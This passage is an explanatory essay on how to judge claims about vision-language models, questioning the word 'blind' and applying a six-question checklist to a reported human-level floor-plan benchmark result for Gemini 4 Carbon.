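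But the word fits particular tasks, not the models as a whole. The four models in the 2024 study scored far above guessing on average, which they could not have done without using the pictures. The later probes are also evidence against the word, because they recovered the right answers from the visual features of models that got the questions wrong. A later version of the paper has the subtitle *Failing to translate detailed visual features into words*, which describes that result more accurately. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who tested models on coloured grids, use the term "digital agnosia". People with visual agnosia can see an object but fail to recognise it.

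Willison is therefore right about the general claim. Calling a model "blind" on one task is reasonable if removing the picture doesn't change its performance, but a low score alone doesn't establish that.

### A checklist for a published claim

Andon Labs writes that Gemini 4 Carbon "now ties" the human baseline on floor plans. The following questions help to judge what that means.

1. **Does the score depend on the pictures?** Mostly. Andon Labs sets zero at the score of a random baseline, which in the first version came from floor plans that models drew without photographs. But the agents keep a notepad from one apartment to the next, so they can learn what apartments are usually like. Part of the score may come from those expectations.

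2. **How strict is the scoring?** It gives partial credit, and half of it depends on which rooms connect. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes the scoring as deterministic, with no language model as judge. In the first version, however, the program identified rooms by their size rank. Suppose a living room opens onto a bedroom and a kitchen, and the bedroom opens onto a bathroom. Someone who draws all three doors correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom matches only two of four distinct connections, for an overlap of 0.5 instead of 1.

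3. **Is the human comparison fair?** Only partly. The human score covers 12 apartments and the model scores cover 50. In the 2025 study, apparently a single person drew the human plans. Every connection was right, and the lost points came largely from room sizes. Petersson and colleagues suspected that another scoring rule would give people a much larger lead.

4. **Do the pictures determine the answer?** Probably for most connections, but 20 photographs may not show every door or the exact size of every room.

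5. **Did the model have tools or practice on similar puzzles?** It worked as an agent with a notepad. Andon Labs kept most of the apartments in the first version private, which makes practice on the same ones less likely.

6. **Does the result carry over to other tasks?** The scoring ignores the shapes of rooms, so a tie says little about exact 3D structure. Gemini 4 Argon, which is close to the human score on floor plans, is almost 38 points behind people on the questions of Guo and colleagues.

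The tie therefore supports only the claim that, under this scoring rule, Gemini 4 Carbon's floor plans for 50 apartments were about as good as the human plans for 12.
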